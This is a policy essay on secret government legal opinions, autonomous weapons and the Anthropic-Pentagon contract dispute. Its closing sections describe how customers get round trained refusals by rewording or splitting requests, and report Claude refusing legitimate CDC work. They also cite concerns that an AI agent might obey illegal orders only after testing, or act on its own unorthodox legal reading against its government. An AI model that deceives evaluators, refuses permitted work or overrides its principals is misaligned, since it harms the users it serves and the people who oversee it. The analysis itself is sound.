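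The facts may not fit the opinion either. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in April 2026 that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion". Senator Tim Kaine, who had read the opinion and the files on about the first 46 strikes, saw a "profound mismatch" between its assumptions and what the military was doing. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange. If Kaine is right, the opinion may not protect everyone who took part. But the files are classified, so he can't show the public what he means.

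The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued to obtain the opinion in December 2025. The Justice Department (2026) told the court that the opinion was only advice, and US Attorney Jay Clayton (2026) called legal advice "only one of many inputs" into the decision. Engelmayer ruled in September 2026 that the Pentagon had in practice adopted the opinion as its law on the strikes. He also noted that a commander could follow the opinion without seeing it if someone else passed on its conclusions (ABC News, *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes*, 2026).

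The opinion was still secret in late November 2026, while the court considered whether the presidential communications privilege protected it (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC*). CBS News reported in *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* that the campaign had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes by September 20. A strike on November 30 killed six more (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

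### The raid in Venezuela

In December 2025, the White House asked OLC whether the president could send troops to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without approval from Congress. US prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug crimes. Officials briefed OLC on the facts on December 22, and its head, T. Elliot Gaiser, signed the memo *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025) the next day.

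Under OLC's test, a president needs Congress only if the nature, scope and duration of an operation make it a "war" in the constitutional sense. Courts have never endorsed this test. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares OLC's Venezuela memo with two earlier opinions. OLC approved sending troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombing would come first, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground troops would follow. The Venezuela plan included both bombing and ground troops, but OLC relied on the two opinions anyway and ignored those limits.

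The lawyers conceded that intelligence agencies had trouble confirming that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking, and that commanders had not described his actions as a direct or imminent threat to US forces. They wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war, but avoided stating outright that it was lawful. The president could then cite their opinion, and they could still say that they had left the decision to him.

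On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured Maduro and his wife. Cuba said 32 of its citizens died. Senate Republicans then voted down an attempt to limit further attacks, Newsday reported. On January 13, the Justice Department released a redacted version of its legal opinion on the operation, according to Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*.

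Because this memo is public, readers can see how one opinion builds on another. Gaiser wrote that OLC would "adopt rather than repeat" the analysis in its earlier opinions on the campaign against the cartels, so the memo rests partly on reasoning that the public can't check. KEYT, a California television station, reports that the memo also cites at length a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then head of OLC. Barr concluded that the president could order arrests abroad even if they violated international law.

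OLC's Venezuela memo also went further than its boat opinion on who may be killed. In the boat opinion, as The Intercept describes it, the drugs are the target and the people aboard are collateral damage. In the Venezuela memo, the lawyers wrote that civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities", which would make them lawful targets. The lawyers cited no authority for this, and Just Security finds that it contradicts the Pentagon's own manual on the law of war, but a future lawyer could now cite the memo as authority.

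### Robodebt

Officials can also ignore a lawyer who says no. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits while truthfully reporting no income. The program would spread those earnings evenly over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits, and the person would receive a demand for repayment. People who could not find old payslips often had no way to prove the calculation wrong.

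In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that this averaging method did not fit the law. The cabinet proposal stated that no change in the law was needed. In 2018, an outside law firm told the department in draft advice that the method was unlawful. Officials never asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for more than a year. Members of an administrative tribunal also ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal, which kept the question from reaching the higher courts.

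The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. According to the Federal Court, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

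A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. She found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding.

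In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025, so further findings may follow.

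Officials in Robodebt used some of the same methods, such as controlling what the cabinet learned and leaving unfavorable advice in draft, although there was no golden shield and no single permissive opinion. Because the error was in software, it affected hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it.

### How much difference do the opinions make?

Perhaps leaders would have done these things even without the legal opinions, since presidents who are set on using force don't seem to need a lawyer's permission. Trump ordered strikes on boats weeks before the date on OLC's opinion. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the administration at first gave no legal justification, according to Just Security.

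The people who carry out orders often want legal protection before they act. The CIA sought it before using its harshest methods on Abu Zubaydah, and its director suspended those methods in June 2004, when their legal support was in doubt. Civilian and military lawyers questioned the boat strikes before they began, according to The Intercept's sources. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, thinks their resistance led to both the president's directive and the "permission slip from OLC".

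Goldsmith explains that soldiers must obey orders but must refuse plainly illegal ones, and that an OLC opinion removes this dilemma. The opinion probably has little effect on whether a president wants a strike, but it has more effect on whether hundreds of people will keep carrying out strikes for over a year.

Another defense of these opinions is that governments need advice they can use. The law on a new kind of operation is often unclear, and a lawyer who forbids everything uncertain will block lawful and necessary acts. Goldsmith argues that if officials could go to prison for trusting legal advice, they would stop asking for it and probably break the law more often. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* contends that OLC could and should have made plausible arguments for the raid under international law.

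These are good reasons to protect a pilot who trusts an opinion, but they don't excuse a poor opinion. Wendel accepts that lawyers disagree about hard cases, but argues that some arguments are much better than others and that advice should be comfortably within the range that experienced lawyers accept. Even so, he would not discipline the head of OLC over the boat opinion. How to hold government lawyers to a higher standard is a question of reform.

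OLC's defenders can also point out that it sometimes says no. In March 2004, Goldsmith concluded that part of a secret surveillance program had no legal basis. President Bush renewed the program anyway, and changed it only after senior officials threatened to resign. In 2011, the acting head of OLC advised that the bombing of Libya had to end or shrink after 60 days unless Congress approved it. President Obama preferred the more permissive view of other lawyers.

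A refusal may not last, either. In 1980, OLC advised that the FBI could not seize a fugitive abroad without the host country's consent. Barr reversed that advice in his 1989 opinion, which OLC later used to support the raid in Venezuela. The office can act as a check, but presidents can ask someone else or wait until new lawyers take over.

### A month of "human judgment"

No OLC opinion on autonomous weapons or military AI appears to be public. The closest official statement is in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which the department's General Counsel issues. According to the manual, the law of war does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons, and the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh harm fall on people, not machines. This reading is reasonable and keeps humans responsible, but it doesn't settle how long before an attack a human may make the decision.

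Suppose the army wants to switch on the hypothetical drone for a month instead of two hours, with a ground station recharging it between flights. Someone asks a lawyer whether a month still allows "appropriate" human judgment under Directive 3000.09. The General Counsel would probably answer, since the directive is a Pentagon policy. If Congress put the same standard into a statute, the question could go to OLC.

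The drone's program office writes the question that the lawyers answer. It asks whether a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, targets and duration before launch, but not whether a drone may hunt over inhabited villages for 30 days with nobody checking what it attacks. The office attaches the results of 300 perfect trials but leaves out that they all took place over open farmland in daylight.

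The lawyer cites the American position that human judgment does not require manual control, and concludes that a month is as acceptable as two hours. That position is well established, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A commander can have some idea of who will be in a square this afternoon, but not of who will be there in four weeks, after the army has left and the harvest has begun.

The army classifies the opinion because it describes the drone's capabilities. Commanders read in a one-line summary that missions of up to 30 days are lawful. If the drone then kills a farmer, the commander can say that the Pentagon's lawyers approved the mission. A supplier that has agreed to let the government use its software for any lawful purpose would have little basis to object. A year later, another lawyer cites the opinion to approve a drone that stays active for six months.

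When a permissive legal opinion covers human soldiers, many people have to act on it. Some misunderstand it, some apply it cautiously, and a few refuse. For the drone, an engineer implements the opinion by raising the maximum time in the mission-planning software from two hours to 720, and the next update applies the new limit to every unit. A careful commander can still choose a shorter time, but once the drone is in the air, nobody is there to look at a truck and decide not to shoot.

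When one legal opinion covers every flight, small errors add up quickly. If a drone mistakes a farm vehicle for an army truck once every five flights and flies twice a day, it would make 12 such mistakes in a month. A fleet of 500 drones used in the same way would make about 6,000.

Another update could restore the two-hour limit everywhere just as fast. But somebody would first have to find out that the drones were attacking farmers and persuade the lawyers to withdraw their advice. And because the drones have no radio link, any already in the air would keep searching until they came back to recharge.

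## Making legal advice a check on those who ask for it

The approval of the month-long drone mission depended on who asked for legal advice, who gave it and who could read it. A government could change any of these, but doing so would cause delay or reduce its secrecy or control.

### A written standard for honest advice

In December 2004, six months after the first interrogation opinion leaked, 19 former OLC lawyers published a set of principles for the office. They asked for "an accurate and honest appraisal of applicable law", even if it got in the way of the president's policy. They rejected the "advocacy model", in which lawyers look for any plausible argument for what the client wants to do. They also urged OLC to give its advice before the government acts, because lawyers who write afterward are under pressure to defend what has already happened.

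One of the 19, David Barron, later ran OLC. In July 2010 he put similar rules into an internal memo on best practices, which he signed on the same day as his opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki. He told his staff to give their best understanding of the law, present the arguments on each side and consult experts in the agencies concerned.

In *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*, the retired Army lawyer Maurer (2026) argues that OLC broke these rules in its Venezuela memo. He borrows the title word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without caring whether they are true. OLC relied on its own opinions about Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 when it assessed the president's constitutional power to order the raid, and it cited neither the Constitution's text nor a court case on that question. Maurer also found no sign that experts in the law of war had reviewed the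 memo. Barron's rules may have contributed to OLC's reliance on its own opinions, since he told lawyers to give past opinions "great weight".

Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, has objected to the standard itself, arguing that it is unreasonable to demand the "best view" of the law in many national security crises. But the bigger weakness is that nobody enforces the principles or the memo. The White House is in the best position to notice when OLC's lawyers ignore them, but it has little reason to object because it has just received the answer it wanted.

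### Who asks and who answers

If only the people who want to act can ask for legal advice, they can avoid questions they don't want answered. If testers and commanders could also write to the lawyers, one of them might ask whether a drone may hunt for targets over villages for a month. Taking these extra questions would lengthen the queue, and opponents of a program could use them to delay it. A legal office could limit both problems by taking such questions only about systems that already need a review.

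Lawyers also have reason to please whoever can replace them. In a 2010 book, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed moving OLC's most important work to a "Supreme Executive Tribunal" inside the executive branch. The Senate would confirm its judges for fixed, staggered terms, so no president could choose them all or dismiss one for an unwelcome answer.

Such a tribunal would be slower than OLC, and presidents might take hard questions to their own White House lawyers instead. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked at OLC, thought Ackerman had exaggerated the office's failings. The proposal is also harder to carry out now that the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to fire executive officials, because fixed terms would offer little protection if the president could end them early.

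### A second lawyer and a record of dissent

A less demanding reform is to have a second lawyer write the best case against the proposed act. This makes it harder to present a disputed reading of the law as settled. In the drone case, the second lawyer would probably ask where the 300 perfect trials took place. Writing the opposing case takes staff and days, so an office might do it only for opinions that allow killing, detention or large-scale seizures of money. The second lawyer should come from another office and see the original files. Otherwise, both lawyers may work from the same misleading summary for the same boss.

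When lawyers still disagree, the office can record the dissent and attach it to the opinion. In early 2003, a Pentagon group studying interrogation methods relied on a new OLC opinion by John Yoo. Senior uniformed lawyers from all four services warned in writing that some of the methods could break the law and expose troops to prosecution. The Pentagon finished its report anyway, but the warnings became public in 2005, while Congress was debating limits on the treatment of prisoners. Congress passed limits that December.

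The dissents did not stop the policy in 2003, but they later proved that officials had been warned. A strong dissent could also weaken the "golden shield", because someone who has read it will find it harder to claim that they reasonably relied on the opinion. But lawyers may write less candidly if they expect their advice to become public, and a nervous commander may treat any dissent as a prohibition.

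### Who sees the opinion

Secrecy keeps outside experts from correcting mistakes. Two Senate bills would have reduced it, but neither became law. A 2008 bill introduced by Senators Russ Feingold and Dianne Feinstein would have made the attorney general tell Congress when the Justice Department advised that the executive branch need not follow a statute. A 2022 bill, the DOJ OLC Transparency Act, would have made the department publish most of OLC's final opinions.

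The narrower duty in the 2008 bill might not cover the opinion on the drone. The opinion interprets the word "appropriate" in the rule on human judgment loosely enough to allow a month without supervision, but it doesn't claim that the army may ignore the rule.

Publishing legal advice in full would reveal military plans, and presidents would lose some confidential advice. The government can often reduce this harm by publishing the legal reasoning without the operational facts, as it did with parts of the Venezuela memo ten days after the raid. Showing the full text only to members of Congress is a weaker check, because they can't tell the public what is wrong with it, as Senator Kaine found with the boat strikes.

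### When an opinion should lapse

A legal opinion with no end date can stay in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed. If the approval of month-long missions lapsed after a year, the army would have to show how the drones had performed before it could fly them again. However, renewal takes lawyers' time, and an approval that lapses during a battle could leave troops unsure what they may do. Renewal also gives new lawyers a chance to loosen the old conditions.

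*Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026) reports that the Air Force's top lawyer, Major General Christopher Eason, rescinded all of his predecessors' advisory opinions, spanning 55 years, as of September 1, 2026. Most answered questions from lawyers in the field about matters such as promotions, discharges and grievances against commanders. An Air Force spokesman said that many relied on rules that no longer exist, and that the office had published no opinions since 2021.

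That is a good reason to retire outdated opinions, but not those that are still correct. The service also gave its lawyers mixed guidance on using the old opinions. The spokesman said they could still use them as "persuasive analytical authority", while the service instructed them in an internal notice not to "cite, rely upon, or apply" them as precedent. Expiry works better when someone has to examine each opinion and either renew it or explain what replaces it.

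OLC's approval of waterboarding relied on claims about Abu Zubaydah that the CIA later abandoned. A legal opinion could list the facts on which its conclusion depends, name the official who vouched for each one, and lapse as soon as any proves false. The drone's approval might depend on daylight, open farmland and a patrol report less than a day old. The mission-planning software could then block any flight that didn't meet those conditions.

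This would prevent officials from using an approval for something the lawyers never considered. It could also stop an operation over a trivial mistake, so the lawyers would have to distinguish the essential facts from the background. Someone outside the program would have to check the facts, since an official who supplied a false one has little reason to report it.

### Military lawyers

Military lawyers, known in the United States as judge advocates or JAGs, advise the commanders who carry out operations and can notice when an approved plan no longer matches what troops are doing. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice that top JAGs give the leaders of their services. But JAGs can't overrule the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), and the administration can remove the most senior JAGs.

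Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force soon after taking office in 2025, calling the officers he dismissed "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Some accounts, including Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), count the Navy's top lawyer among them. The statute still protected independent advice, but every military lawyer could now see that giving it might get them fired. Eason, Hegseth's choice for the Air Force job, came from the Oklahoma National Guard. According to Savage, all previous holders of the job had risen through active-duty service as JAGs.

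On March 11, 2026, Hegseth ordered a review of how the services divide work between JAGs and their civilian general counsels, who are political appointees. In *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), he wrote that the two groups duplicated each other's work, that their lines of responsibility were unclear, and that JAGs were doing civilian jobs when commanders needed them.

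A person inside the Pentagon's legal system told Defense One that the review was probably "a way to reduce accountability" by giving more decisions to political appointees. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, called Hegseth's message hypocritical because the administration had approved lending more than 600 JAGs to the Justice Department as immigration judges. Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former JAG, agreed with Hegseth that the roles needed to be defined more clearly. He hoped the services would move JAGs closer to commanders without reducing the number of JAGs.

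The order is milder than the critics feared. Hegseth told the services to preserve the JAGs' legal independence and made higher ranks possible for some senior JAGs. His recommended division would leave the law of armed conflict and military operations with the JAGs and give purchasing and contracts to the general counsels. Neither list includes weapons reviews, which involve both buying a weapon and the law of armed conflict, so a service could argue for giving them to either office.

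The public has seen few results. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes, but the Pentagon refused to describe the findings. In May, Hegseth created a second, open-ended review under the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) reports that this panel will send Hegseth interim reports instead of a final one. In 2025, the Pentagon had shut down an independent panel on military justice that reported to Congress, according to Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel*. The new panel covers more subjects than that one did, but it answers to Hegseth, whose conduct worries the critics.

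Lepper also told Defense One that, according to serving JAGs, nobody was asking for their views on the boat strikes or the war in Iran, and others wrote the opinions and handed them to the JAGs to carry out. This account is secondhand and hard to check because the opinions are secret. Not every departure is evidence of political pressure. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced his retirement in July, nearly a year early. In *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026), he said he had lived apart from his wife for two years and wanted to put his family first.

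Congress has shown some interest in how the Pentagon uses its lawyers. Novelly (2026) reports in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* that Republican lawmakers removed a provision from a draft of the defense bill that would have limited lending JAGs to civilian agencies. A bipartisan provision would instead have congressional auditors study how the lending affects readiness and morale. That study could show how many lawyers are missing, but it would not show whether commanders listen to those who remain.

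### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

A permissive legal opinion has little effect if nobody will act on it, but governments can get around this by replacing reluctant people with obedient software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, particularly in government, be designed to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The paper uses "AI agent" to mean software that can do what a human expert can do on a computer.

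O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that break the law for their users whenever they expect to get away with it. Fear of prison or a lawsuit may make human officials hesitate, but it doesn't restrain software. They imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, leaving the prisoner with permanently damaged eyesight. The prisoner could seek damages from a human warden but can't sue the software, and might not be able to sue the government either in a state with strong legal immunity.

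Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually had programmers translate legal rules into code, which works badly for words like "appropriate" and "feasible". O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on AI's ability to read ordinary legal texts. An agent could find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Before using an agent in a sensitive government job, officials would have to show that it follows the law. The proposal would start with the most important rules, such as central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and might let an agent take some legal risks.

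In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can build in legal compliance that lasts. An agent might refuse illegal orders during tests and obey them later, or its owner might retrain it. Built-in legal compliance wouldn't work in the hypothetical drone alone, because its image-matching software doesn't read legal texts. It could work in an AI agent that planned the drone's missions, which could, for example, refuse to raise the time limit from two hours to 720.

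### Whose reading of the law should an agent follow?

Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers have approved month-long missions. If the planning agent must accept their reading of the law, it will raise the limit without objection. Its owner would then define the law it follows, and a permissive legal opinion would secure compliance even more reliably than it does with people, because no copy of the agent would hesitate.

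Letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law creates a different danger. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. Every copy of the agent could make the same mistake at once, and voters can't remove software that overrules their government. The agent would also depend on the facts in its files. If the program office left out where the trials took place, the agent could read the law perfectly and still miss the problem.

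O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. Relying on predicted court rulings ties the agent to an authority outside the executive branch. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive, including much of the law on using force abroad. In the boat-strike case, the judge was deciding whether the public could see OLC's opinion, not whether the strikes were legal.

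*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical system that would check each act by an AI agent against the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. The paper does not list internal legal advice among these sources, so a secret opinion would not automatically change what the agent may do. But someone would still have to decide which laws apply and how to express them in the system, and a government could pressure that person.

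O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether the Constitution allows Congress to require agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation of the law, which normally binds the executive branch. They are wary of giving one judge power over every agent, so they suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

The most workable answer may be to let official legal opinions narrow what an agent does, but not expand it on their own. If the agent found a serious conflict between an opinion and the published law, it would stop and pass the task to a named human with an explanation. Elected leaders would keep the final decision, but they would again need a person willing to carry out the act and answer for it.

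This would not suit missile defenses, which leave no time to ask. It would also fail if one official could approve thousands of refused tasks with a single click. Congress could reduce disputes by banning specific acts in plain terms, such as attacks on shipwrecked survivors, so that less would depend on how someone interprets a word like "appropriate".

### Would stronger checks make lawyers too cautious?

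Excessive caution can cost lives. In August 2001, an FBI agent in New York wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who took part in the September 11 attacks a few weeks later. Colleagues kept him out because they wrongly believed that the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations required it. The 9/11 Commission could not say that a wider search would have found al-Mihdhar in time.

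A second lawyer could also help prevent this kind of error by arguing that a cautious reading forbids more than the law does. An office could record its refusals, review them the same way as its approvals, and look for a lawful alternative each time it said no. For the drone, that might be a two-hour flight over fields that a patrol has just checked.

After Hegseth's firings, the incentives at the top of the American government don't seem to favor caution. More checks would partly offset this, and they don't have to include punishing lawyers for honest mistakes.

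Speed is a harder problem, because a second lawyer and an independent check of the facts may take days. In emergencies, an office could issue provisional opinions within hours, which would lapse after a few days unless a full review confirmed them. An army under attack could then get permission for a two-hour drone flight the same afternoon, but would have to wait longer for permission to leave the drone on for a month.

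## Supplier contracts and review inside companies

The company that supplies a high-risk system can also limit how customers use it. Its engineers often know better than the customer how the software fails, and they can object before anyone gets hurt. But the company wants the customer's money, and it may not know how the customer uses the software once it runs on a secret network.

### Four ways to limit use

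| Limit | How the supplier enforces it | How a customer can avoid it in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, often set out in a usage policy | Ends the contract or sues after learning of a breach | Hides the use, or interprets the terms narrowly |
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse certain requests | Rewords a request, splits it into harmless-looking steps, or obtains a version that refuses less |
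| Monitoring | Scans requests for banned uses and blocks them | Runs the model on a network that the supplier can't see |
| Cutting off service | Closes the account or withholds new versions | Keeps running the copy it has, or changes supplier |

Most of these limits weaken on a classified network. Anthropic sold the Pentagon a special version of its model Claude under a policy that banned two uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the ban as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a copy the Pentagon had already installed. A built-in safeguard scored each request for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

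Restrictions trained into a model are harder to avoid because they stay in the model wherever it is used. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

A model also receives only the request, which may not reveal its purpose. Suppose the hypothetical drone's headquarters uses a language model whose supplier bans "lethal autonomous warfare". A planner asks the model to rank 40 villages by the chance of finding army trucks there, then sends the drone to the top-ranked village. The army's lawyers could argue that the language model was not used for autonomous warfare, because a human chose the village and another company's software chose the truck. The supplier might disagree, but it could object only if it learned about the mission.

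When a system runs on a classified network, the supplier's most reliable leverage over the customer is to withhold the next version. This works slowly, because the customer can keep using the old version until a competitor offers something better.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An any-lawful-use clause lets a government use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept one before putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, while the two were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

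Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and it argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The first refusal mainly concerned future uses. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

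The January raid in Venezuela increased the mistrust. Claude was reportedly used in the operation, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about this. Michael took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

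On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

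Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

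### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order, but published only excerpts of the contract. Under these terms, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The protection in that sentence depends on what the law and Pentagon policy already require. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not manual control, so the Pentagon's lawyers could conclude that no policy requires human control of the hypothetical drone, and that the contract therefore lets an OpenAI model choose its targets.

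The excerpts also cite the directive by its January 2023 date. OpenAI argued that this holds the Pentagon to that version even if the department later weakens the directive. That would usefully preserve the directive's testing requirements, but it would not add a duty of human control, which the directive never contained.

After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban is clearer than the weapons clause, but the word "intentionally" weakens it. An agency might gather data on many Americans while looking for foreigners and call that collection incidental.

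OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These measures could give it more insight into secret work than Anthropic had. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the filters block and what the cleared staff can see.

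### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of the two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company under the other law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found that the law targets hidden attacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

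According to Lin, the Pentagon's entire reasoning was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and later argued only that the company might deliver a corrupted update.

The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing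 a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deception because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern seems justified, since every developer trains its models to behave in certain ways and not others. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly builds in a limit could be a security risk in the same legal sense as one that hides malicious code.

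NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum on national security AI, ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. A company can do this without breaking a law or its contract, so a supplier that keeps insisting on its own limits could lose its contracts even if no one accuses it of sabotage.

Only one of the two designations therefore stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case was still open that month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

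The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic without waiting for the courts, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the change was nearly complete. Even a final victory in court might not bring Anthropic's limits back, because Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Anthropic could still win the right to refuse without further punishment, which matters because the company told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

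### The argument for any-lawful-use clauses

The argument has three premises:

1. An elected government, and not a company, should decide how to defend the country.
2. The law already limits what the government may do.
3. A supplier that can veto lawful uses endangers military operations.

If all three are true, a supplier has no good reason to add limits of its own.

The first premise is largely right. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

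But refusing to sell something is different from deciding how a war is fought. The Pentagon could buy from someone else. In 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The premise would count more heavily against suppliers if only one company made a vital product, or if all of them refused together. The government is elected, but Congress never voted on the any-lawful-use rule, which came from a memo by the defense secretary.

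The second premise is the weakest, because the law leaves much undecided about both of the refused uses. No American statute generally requires a human to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks. The law of war sets no maximum error rate for software, so a supplier that knows its model often misidentifies trucks can't cite a legal limit that the model exceeds.

Surveillance law has a similar gap. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. Analysts used to have to read such records by hand, which limited how many people they could follow. AI removes much of that limit without any change in the law. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, described the breadth of the government's data collection to the appeals court in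 support of Anthropic.

Even where the law is clear, the government's own lawyers usually decide what it allows, sometimes in secret opinions like the one on the boat strikes. In practice, "any lawful use" can therefore mean any use those lawyers have approved. A supplier that suspects a use is illegal may not be allowed to read the opinion that permits it.

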